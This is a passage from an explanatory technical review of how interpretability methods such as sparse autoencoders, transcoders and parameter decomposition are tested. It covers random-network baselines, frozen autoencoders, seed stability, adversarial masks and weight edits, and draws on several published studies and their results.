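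The planted truth is also too coarse to test most decomposition methods. It specifies which heads and MLPs carry each variable but not which directions or weights within them, so we can't use it to check whether a transcoder's latents or a parameter method's subcomponents are correct. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders because their networks have so few features. The networks with shared MLPs might be more suitable, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso warn that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, either the autoencoder or the training that was supposed to plant them could be at fault.

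## Comparisons with random networks and random components

One way to test a method is to plant a mechanism and see whether the method finds it. Another is to compare its results with a null baseline, a case in which nothing was learned, such as a network with random weights or a dictionary of random directions. If a method scores 0.9 on both a trained network and a random one, the score is no evidence that it found anything the network learned. If it scores 0.9 on the trained network and 0.6 on the random one, training made some difference, but we still have to find out what. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) brought this kind of check to interpretability and showed that some popular methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image gave almost the same picture after the network's weights were randomised.

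### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which appeared at ICLR 2026. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and prepared five versions of each.

| Version | What is random | What remains |
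|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions | The learned token vectors, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | All weights | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training began | The scale at which the designers initialised the weights |
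| Control | The token vectors, drawn afresh every time a token appears | The trained weights, but no link between a token and its vector |

The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of each version, with 32 latents active at a time. A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder. To score each description, a language model used it to judge whether marked tokens in passages of text activated the latent.

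In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were also much closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either version and the control. The comparison could not include one standard measure, which is how much worse a language model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. A random model already predicts so badly that the replacement cannot make its predictions meaningfully worse.

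Description scores also barely changed with the quality of the autoencoder. Autoencoders with only twice as many latents as dimensions, and only four latents active at a time, reconstructed much worse than the standard ones, but their descriptions scored about as well.

The overlap isn't universal, as the randomised versions of the smaller Pythia models scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare, whereas most concepts in language are. They measured the variation between random seeds only for the smallest model, so small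 differences in the larger ones may not mean much.

### Why a random network has readable latents

A random transformer has learned nothing, but its input is still text. The word "small" is embedded as the same vector every time, and each layer only adds to the residual stream, so part of that vector reaches the end of the network unchanged. The rest passes through random but fixed matrices, which treat "small" the same way every time.

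Suppose the input vector is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where z holds the strengths of the features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same features with the same strengths, along new directions. The nonlinearities complicate this but need not destroy it. An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for "small" deep inside a network that has never been trained. The control supports this explanation. Once a word no longer has a consistent vector, the description scores collapse, even though the weights are the trained ones.

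Random layers may also create some sparse structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise, which contains no features, through a random two-layer MLP. Autoencoders compressed the outputs almost as efficiently as they compressed outputs from data with planted features. The researchers did not determine how much of their result for language models comes from random layers preserving structure in the text and how much comes from the layers creating new structure.

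If this account is right, the latents of random networks should mostly respond to single words. Heap and colleagues tested this by calculating the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is zero if the latent fires on only one token and 3 bits if its activity is spread equally over eight. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it stayed lower and did not increase in the same way.

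Entropy can't replace the description score, because the control had the highest entropy, with latents that fired on many unrelated tokens. But the two measures together separate the versions. In the randomised models, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

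The descriptions can hide the difference. In one re-randomised network, a latent activated on the word "small" in all of its top examples, but the language model described it as responding to adjectives of size, among other things. Someone who read only the description might think the network had a general concept of size.

These autoencoders may have described the random networks accurately, since those networks do contain information about which word is present. The comparison undermines the inference that a high-scoring feature was *learned*. It does not show that autoencoders trained on real models find nothing more, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim this.

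### Freezing part of the autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's findings consist of its decoder directions and the conditions under which its encoder activates them. If the standard scores measure discovery, they reasoned, fixing either of these at random should lower the scores a great deal. They built three baselines:

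- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change, while the encoder learns freely.
- **Frozen encoder:** each latent reads from a fixed random direction, while its threshold and its decoder direction are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.

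The researchers trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma, with an average of 160 latents active. For each baseline, it uses the type of random start they chose for their main results.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
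| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but the supporting figures come from two different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.79 on explained variance, against 0.85 for the fully trained autoencoders, 0.87 on interpretability (against 0.90) and 0.73 on causal editing (against 0.72). The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing (against 0.72). No single baseline did this well on all four measures.

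It is also too strong to say that the baselines "match" the fully trained autoencoder. Across all the layers, models and baselines that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. They trained each version with only three random seeds, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the two versions are equally good.

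A more serious problem is that some scores do not depend on the frozen part. Sparse probing and the description score use only the encoder, which is why shuffling an autoencoder's decoder hardly affected them in Chanin's experiments. The encoder is still free to learn when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. The probing result of 0.69 against 0.72 therefore compares two learned encoders, so the similar scores are not surprising.

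The frozen encoder is the appropriate null baseline for these scores, and the gap between it and the trained autoencoder is wider. With one latent, it scored 0.638 on probing, where guessing would give 0.5. That is about 60 per cent of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, even though the frozen encoder's directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since probing picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept and some will fit by chance. On interpretability, only about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90.

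The causal editing test, RAVEL, does use the decoder, but its scale is misleading because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The test changes latents to alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, while leaving others alone, such as the language people speak there, and the score averages success at the two. An edit that does nothing fails completely at the first and succeeds completely at the second. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485. The fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.527, so a baseline on that model had little success to match. The results at layer 12 of Gemma are more informative. There the trained autoencoder scored well above 0.5, the frozen decoder scored close to 0.5, and only the soft-frozen decoder scored about as well as the trained autoencoder.

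### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

Much of the case therefore rests on the soft-frozen decoder being nearly random. Take a random starting direction r and any target direction t perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The vector

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

also has length 1. Its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine similarity with t is 0.6.

The activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Almost any feature is therefore nearly perpendicular to a latent's starting direction, and training can move each latent to a similarity of about 0.6 with any one feature. Among 73,728 truly random directions, the best match for a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.09.

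Korznikov and colleagues argue that the constraint on a soft-frozen decoder makes meaningful alignment practically impossible. They calculate that the probability of a given feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This calculation is for a latent pointing exactly along the feature, so it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6. The trained autoencoders that Chanin tested on SynthSAEBench had average similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 with the planted features, so a soft-frozen decoder could in principle do as well as the weaker of them.

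They also tried tighter constraints. This table adds the highest similarity that each constraint allows with a perpendicular target. The frozen decoder here has the same type of random start as the soft-frozen ones, not the type it had in the earlier table. With this start, its explained variance is much lower (0.430 instead of 0.570), but its other two scores differ only slightly.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular target | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
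|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95, but the last two rows suggest that small movements from a random start contain much of what the decoder learns. At 0.95, the learned part makes up only about a tenth of each direction's squared length, yet removing it lowers explained variance from 0.691 to 0.430 and causal editing from 0.681 to 0.562. The probing score shows no such drop, as expected, because it doesn't depend on the decoder.

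The soft-frozen decoder was meant to test whether autoencoders train "lazily", lowering the loss through small adjustments without finding new directions. In one JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, against a final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still close to their starting points. This is good evidence that small movements are enough for good reconstruction. It does not show that the movements are meaningless, because in 2,304 dimensions a direction can move decisively towards a feature while staying close to its start.

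A narrower result still holds. Probing with one latent barely separates learned decoder directions from random ones, and random encoder directions score well enough that a modest probing score means little. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture train all three baselines alongside it and look at the gap on each score separately.

### When the selection does the work

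Probing succeeds with random latents partly because it selects among them. Methods that learn which parts of a network to keep can succeed for the same reason, on a much larger scale.

In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that classified images as accurately as a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network. They gave every weight in the random network a score, then trained the scores while leaving the weights unchanged, keeping only the weights with the highest scores in each layer.

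Their explanation is that there are so many subnetworks to choose from. If a given subnetwork has probability q of being good enough, and there are S of them, the probability that none is good enough is roughly

(1 − q)ˢ

Real networks have millions of weights, but even 24 weights have almost 17 million subsets. If each subset had a one-in-a-million chance of working, independently of the others, the probability that none worked would be less than one in 10 million. The subsets are not actually independent, because they share weights.

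The same is true of language models. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) built every layer of a translation model from the same random matrices, with a different learned mask for each layer. With pretrained word vectors, these masked models reached 98 per cent of a small trained transformer's translation score on one task and 92 per cent of a larger one's on another.

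In these networks, the learned information is in the mask. A researcher who uses a learned mask to find "the subnetwork responsible for translation" in a trained model might therefore find a subnetwork created by training the mask, rather than one the model already had. Good performance by the selected parts does not rule this out, because selected parts of a random network can also perform well.

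Parameter decomposition also has a learned selector, which chooses subcomponents separately for each input. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD, about 205 of nearly 10,000 active subcomponents count as important at each position in the text. Specifying one such subset takes about 1,400 bits, and specifying one of the model's 50,277 possible next tokens takes about 16, so the choice of subset could in principle encode the next token many times over.

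Some selectors could exploit this more easily than others. In SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent its own very small network, whose only input was how far the activations pointed along the direction the subcomponent reads from. These networks can't coordinate with each other. VPD replaced them with a single transformer that can use all of the text so far, so VPD needs stronger protection.

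SPD protects against this by sampling each mask between the causal importance and 1, so the selector sets only a lower limit. Suppose a layer with random weights adds together two parts, which multiply the input by 2 and by 5. A learned mask can make this layer double its input by deleting the second part. In SPD, giving the second part a causal importance of 0 doesn't delete it, because its mask is still sampled between 0 and 1. The sampled layer will multiply its input by anything from 2 to 7, and the loss will penalise the variation.

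The VPD results give some evidence that this works. The model's prediction error was 2.99 with the importances as masks, 2.84 with random masks above them, and 2.72 with every subcomponent fully on, compared with 2.71 for the original model. If the selector were building the answer by deleting the right parts, the error should have been lowest with the selector's own masks and risen as the deleted parts returned. This is reassuring about typical combinations of parts, but the decomposition fails on the worst combinations, which enough adversarial optimisation can find.

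A more direct check would be to run VPD on a copy of the language model with random weights. If the random copy needed as few subcomponents per input as the trained model for the same output error, sparsity would not be evidence of learned mechanisms. The compressed-computation network has a similar problem, since its input matrix would split neatly by feature even if its weights were random.

### Explanations as statistical hypotheses

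A single random network gives only a rough comparison, because another one might score higher or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more formal approach, in which researchers treat an explanation as a hypothesis inferred from limited data, test it against explicit alternatives, and report how uncertain it is. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

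The proposed test works as follows. Choose a score, apply the method to the trained network, then apply the same method to B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomised networks do as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

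The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Three experiments used 100 randomised networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. At no layer did they significantly beat probes on randomised copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes for whether a word was a noun, a verb and so on significantly beat the randomised copies only in BERT's middle layers.
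- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The token vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the difference was highly significant.

A researcher who compared these probes only with guessing would have credited the network with computing information that was already in its input. The better measure is how much the trained layers add to that information.

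Randomising all the weights does not rule out every such artifact, although *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that it does. A test at the 5 per cent level still lets through up to one false result in 20, and testing many layers or latents brings back the multiple-comparisons problem that the dead salmon illustrated. The version of BERT tested has 12 layers, so the simplest correction is to divide the threshold by 12, which lowers it to about 0.004. Reaching that would take at least 239 randomised networks instead of 100.

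Repeating the comparison with many randomised networks is practical for probes, but an autoencoder has to be trained again for each network. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours of GPU time per autoencoder, so even 20 randomised networks would take 240 hours for one layer.

Besides randomising everything, researchers can randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels, use a partly trained checkpoint, or rotate the activations at random. Each tests a different claim, and some are useless for certain methods. For example, if we rotate all the activations and train a new sparse autoencoder on them, it can reach exactly the same reconstruction error and sparsity as before by rotating its own directions to match, so a tie with that baseline would be uninformative.

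### What a null baseline can and cannot settle

If someone argues that a network must have learned certain features because an autoencoder's latents have good descriptions, an equally good score on a random network refutes the argument. The conclusion might still be true. Heap and colleagues' trained models did contain more complex latents than the random ones, but the description score did not reflect this difference.

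A tie can also result from the choice of test data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the image experiments with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the 2018 tests, now highlighted the relevant object when applied to trained networks and gave visibly different results for random ones. When an image contains only one object, a method can highlight it using little information about the network. Description scores may be uninformative for a similar reason when single words in the text account for most latents.

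Beating the random baseline shows that training affected the score, but a network can learn a feature without using it, and a partly wrong description of a feature can still score far above chance. For example, the latent in Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S would probably score much higher than any latent from a random network, even though it misses the word "short".

A null baseline also cannot help us choose between two explanations that both outperform it. For example, the per-layer transcoders and the cross-layer transcoder yielded different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence, but both might easily outperform counterparts trained on a random network.

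## Checks on language models whose mechanisms are unknown

Nobody designed the mechanisms of an ordinary language model, so there is no known correct answer to compare a decomposition with. Researchers can still test for properties that a correct decomposition should have. For instance, its parts should reproduce the model's output, and editing one part should change only the behaviour that part is responsible for. Failing such a test counts against a decomposition, but passing is harder to interpret because degenerate solutions can also pass many of these tests.

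Bushnaq and colleagues ran a wide range of these checks on VPD, their own method. Their language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices (all except those that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions) into 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of these were still in use. On average, 205 were important at each position in the text, or between eight and nine per matrix.

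### Output match under different masks

The simplest test is to run the model on its subcomponents and see how well it still predicts text. The result depends on which subcomponents stay on. All the decomposed versions in this table leave out the remainder.

| What stays on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82% |
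| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when its loss was equally high. Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a rise of only 0.01 is equivalent to removing the last 18 per cent of the training compute. When the importances serve as masks, the loss rises by 0.28, so the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability. The original model predicted equally well after 9 per cent of its training.

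Bushnaq and colleagues found only one comparable figure for another method. A sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered 10 per cent when it replaced the activations at a single layer of GPT-4. VPD recovered about as much while replacing nearly the whole model, but that model was tiny. The comparison also assumes that both models used their training equally efficiently.

This test can reveal that a decomposition has left out something the model often uses. It is less sensitive to mechanisms the model rarely uses, because they hardly affect the average. It also can't show that the network has been split into parts, since a single component equal to the whole network would recover 100 per cent.

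### Worst-case masks

An adversary can instead search for the most damaging way to ablate the subcomponents marked as unimportant. The longer it searches, the further the output diverges from the original model's.

| Steps of search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens the same probability would diverge by at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model is doing much worse than uniform guessing. It assigns high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the adversary has changed only parts that were supposed not to matter.

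These figures would be easier to judge with a reference point, because some vulnerability is normal in a network with superposition and the table doesn't show how much. Running the same attack on a network with known mechanisms and on a deliberately spurious decomposition would show which one VPD's result resembles more.

Testing against an adversary changes the explanations of individual predictions. Given the text "< u , v", the original model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that accounts for this prediction. They needed 14 subcomponents when they switched off everything outside the set. That set failed completely when an adversary could partly restore the others, and a set chosen to withstand the adversary was much larger.

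They then removed the output of the second layer's attention at the final position. In the original model, the probability of ">" fell to 0.015. In the larger set, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed close to 1 with the unimportant subcomponents switched off. Someone using only the weaker test would have concluded that this attention layer was irrelevant, although it is essential in the original model. This evidence is unusually direct, but it comes from only one prompt.

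### Replacing layers with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLPs at once. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD raised the prediction loss less at the same sparsity. This held whether they measured sparsity by active parts per module, active parts per MLP output, or active parameters.

The comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When the researchers retrained the transcoders on the final output, VPD's lead disappeared. In one matched test, per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

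However, the retrained transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. A transcoder in the middle of the model can receive either the clean input that the original model would have computed at that point or an input that contains the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of an MLP should work about equally well on both. This table gives the rise in prediction loss for per-layer transcoders and for VPD.

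| Method | Clean inputs | Inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. This is probably because transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors, which has nothing to do with how the original MLPs work. Comparing outputs under the training conditions would not have revealed this.

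Transcoders trained one layer at a time were less fragile. They raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when inserted individually and by 0.56 to 0.99 when inserted together. VPD's consistency is partly a result of its training, which masks randomly selected subcomponents in randomly selected matrices and so covers situations much like these. VPD overfits less to one set of conditions, but its success here is not a fully independent test.

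### More capacity

If a method is finding a fixed set of mechanisms, it should stop adding parts once it has found them all. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each run ended with 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents that were active at least once in a million tokens, a stricter standard than the one used for the figure of 9,972. Sparsity and reconstruction stayed about the same. By contrast, when they enlarged transcoders from about 4,000 latents to about 32,000, nearly all the new latents came into use.

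To test whether the larger transcoders were splitting old latents, they compared output directions and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one match in the large one. For the smallest and largest VPD runs, the figure was 2.7 per cent. The transcoder result is good evidence of splitting, but the VPD result is weaker evidence against it. Separate VPD runs do not resemble each other closely, so a subcomponent might lack a second match because it has no match.

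A constant count rules out a lookup table that grows to fill the space available, but not a wrong division that happens to have a fixed size. An undivided network would pass, because it has one component at every capacity. The penalties could also be setting the number of components, as they did when SPD split the compressed-computation network's output matrix, and changing only the capacity would not reveal that.

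The problem with sparse autoencoders goes beyond the number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. The first technique, stitching, inserts latents from a large autoencoder into a small one. Some improve the small autoencoder's performance, so it must have been missing information. Others can only replace similar latents it already had.

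The second technique trains a new autoencoder on the decoder directions of an existing one. Many of the existing autoencoder's latents were combinations of latents from a smaller autoencoder, so they were not indivisible. Small autoencoders miss some features and large ones contain latents that combine several, so no size is obviously right. Leask suggests either finding a different approach or choosing the size that suits the task.

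### Different random seeds

Another common test is to repeat the decomposition with a different random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues used five seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average similarity between seeds |
|---|---|
| VPD, directions read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written to | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
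| VPD, subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is the most relevant for VPD, because each subcomponent pairs a read direction with a write direction. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by that of their write directions, so a pair that scores 0.5 on each scores only 0.25 overall. VPD's subcomponents are far more similar than expected by chance, but most do not reappear in even roughly the same form.

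Transcoders trained in the usual way do much better on this test and much worse on the capacity test, so a method can evidently pass either one and fail the other. High agreement between runs may only reflect a bias they share. Singular value decomposition, an extreme case, gives essentially the same answer every time but cannot find mechanisms in superposition.

Low agreement between seeds is also hard to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, and they consider mechanistic faithfulness more important than such agreement. Disagreement is sometimes harmless, since many different pairs of subcomponents could make up the inserted identity matrix equally well. If this were the main reason for VPD's low score, grouping related subcomponents should have raised the score a lot, but it rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. However, the researchers had not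 tuned the grouping carefully.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders that used ReLU and a penalty on total activity agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity. Yet TopK autoencoders recovered planted features best in the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is another reason not to treat stability as a measure of accuracy.

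Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement is less damaging than one would expect from the 30 per cent figure. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In a synthetic model, autoencoders with different seeds learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into latents differently. Comparing subspaces may therefore be better than comparing individual latents.

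Agreement between seeds was much better when researchers decomposed only a small part of the network's behaviour. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, which shares an author with the VPD paper, applied a modified method to the same 67-million-parameter model. The targets were two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two seeds produced closely matching subcomponents, especially in the directions they read from. Part of that agreement may be automatic, because two short prompts produce activations in only a small region of the space, which limits how much the read directions can differ.

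The paper also includes a consistency test that doesn't depend on seeds. Decomposing the numpy and pandas prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which had a strong match in separate decompositions of the two prompts. Of those 69, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one and 32 both. We would expect this if the method were finding reusable parts instead of producing a new set for each target.

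### Coherent patterns of activity

In an intruder test, a language model sees several passages on which a part is active and one on which the part is inactive, and has to pick the odd one out. With five passages, guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues found that VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way and better than transcoders trained on the final output.

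VPD's intruder score depended heavily on ignoring importances below 0.1. The researchers argue that the parts this threshold removes contribute almost nothing, since the prediction loss is 2.94 without the threshold and 2.95 with it. That seems reasonable, and it is better than choosing a threshold only because it improves the intruder score.

A high score would show that a part is active on similar-looking inputs, but not what the part does. Latents from an untrained network could score highly by responding to single words, and a decomposition in which every part had the same meaning could also score highly. In VPD, some of the coherence may come from the auxiliary network, which determines when each subcomponent is important and has access to the whole text. Freezing the subcomponents at random values and training only the auxiliary network would show how much of the coherence comes from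 that network.

### Editing the weights

Editing a part tests what it does, not just when it is active. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on other colons. After they changed its write direction to favour the letter "o", the model turned emoticons into surprised faces.

They compared this edit with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With only 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on text near the emoticons but more on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer on both. The researchers stress that the investigation was preliminary and that they picked an easy case. The edit shows that the subcomponent reads something specific to emoticons, but it overwrites the original write direction and so does not test whether that direction was right.

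The blog post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, written at Goodfire, the company where most of the VPD work took place, describes a more informative edit. The edit was meant to destroy the same small model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Only one number was trained, the scale of a subcomponent that an automatic label had associated with German alone. Training on four German tokens was enough to reduce German predictions to chance with little damage to English, whereas LoRA needed 32.

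The edit left French and Spanish almost untouched, even though the training objective did not include them. LoRA usually damaged both, even when confined to the matrix that contained the German subcomponent, so editing in the right place was not enough. The edit also exposed a likely error in the subcomponent's label. It damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that the subcomponent was not purely German.

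According to the post, the comparison was slightly uneven because VPD had already processed a great deal of German text before the edit began. The comparison also did not include a sparse autoencoder. The most effective setting reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of reducing the subcomponent to zero, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute to German.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* gives a more direct test of write directions. In a 12-layer model, the researchers swapped the write directions of subcomponents specific to the numpy and pandas prompts and left their read directions unchanged. The edited models completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and their predictions on most other text barely changed. This is better evidence than success on the training objective, because the training loss does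 not reward subcomponents for being exchangeable. The researchers chose two pairs of subcomponents in advance and tried no others.

They also edited a simpler decomposition trained only on the two prompts. It reproduced the model's output on both, but removing any of its subcomponents badly disrupted the model's output on unrelated text. These side effects showed that the decomposition was degenerate, which the output test had not revealed.

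A successful edit doesn't prove that a decomposition has found a mechanism, because LoRA can also edit a model very precisely, using additions that weren't part of the original network. A decomposition gains support when it predicts effects that nobody trained for, such as an edit leaving French and Spanish intact.

### Interventions in circuit tracing

Researchers who trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders need such tests more, because the replacement model may compute the right output differently from the original model. They therefore test the circuits in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues suppress a group of latents by changing the original model's activations along the directions those latents write to, then check whether later latents and the output respond as the traced circuit predicts.

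This can expose a circuit that has no bearing on the original model, but some shortcuts would pass this test. In the small Boolean network, for example, one of the transcoder's lookup-table latents wrote both the intermediate values e and g and the final answer. If we subtract that latent's e and g from the original network, the second layer receives nothing and the answer disappears. The shortcut account predicts this result, even though it leaves out the second step. Setting only e to zero would reveal the mistake, but manipulating the latent changes e and g together. Experiments that manipulate only the parts a method supplies may never separate two steps that the method has merged.

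Agreement with earlier research is a further check. Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small with their own method and looked for the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for sentences about Mary and John. They identified components that matched several of its known steps. Deleting one pair of these components from the weights largely removed the attention pattern that Wang and colleagues had described in one head, which is good causal evidence for that pair. The other matches are less surprising, since there were 442,368 components to search and the researchers knew what they were looking for.

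### Tests by outside researchers

Two groups other than VPD's developers tested it in 2026, and both had disappointing results. Cao and colleagues used it to decompose one matrix in each of three models. They measured intruder scores and how selectively they could edit a feature by deleting the components most closely connected with it. A score of 1 on the editing test means deleting randomly chosen components would have been just as selective. The table gives their results for edits to a single feature.

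| Test | Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder score (chance is 0.20) | VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Their own method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Selectivity of edits (random is 1) | VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| | Their own method | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were at most barely more coherent than chance. Ignoring low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, did not help. In Gemma, different components also tended to be active on the same tokens, which is a sign of redundancy.

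These results come from researchers with a rival method, and the editing test suits that method. The test defines features with a sparse autoencoder, and the rival method learns its components together with a very similar model of the activations. VPD may also have been at a disadvantage because it learns mainly from changes in the model's final output. In a deep model, changing one matrix might hardly affect that output, leaving VPD little to learn from. Adding a loss on the matrix's own output improved VPD's intruder scores slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24.

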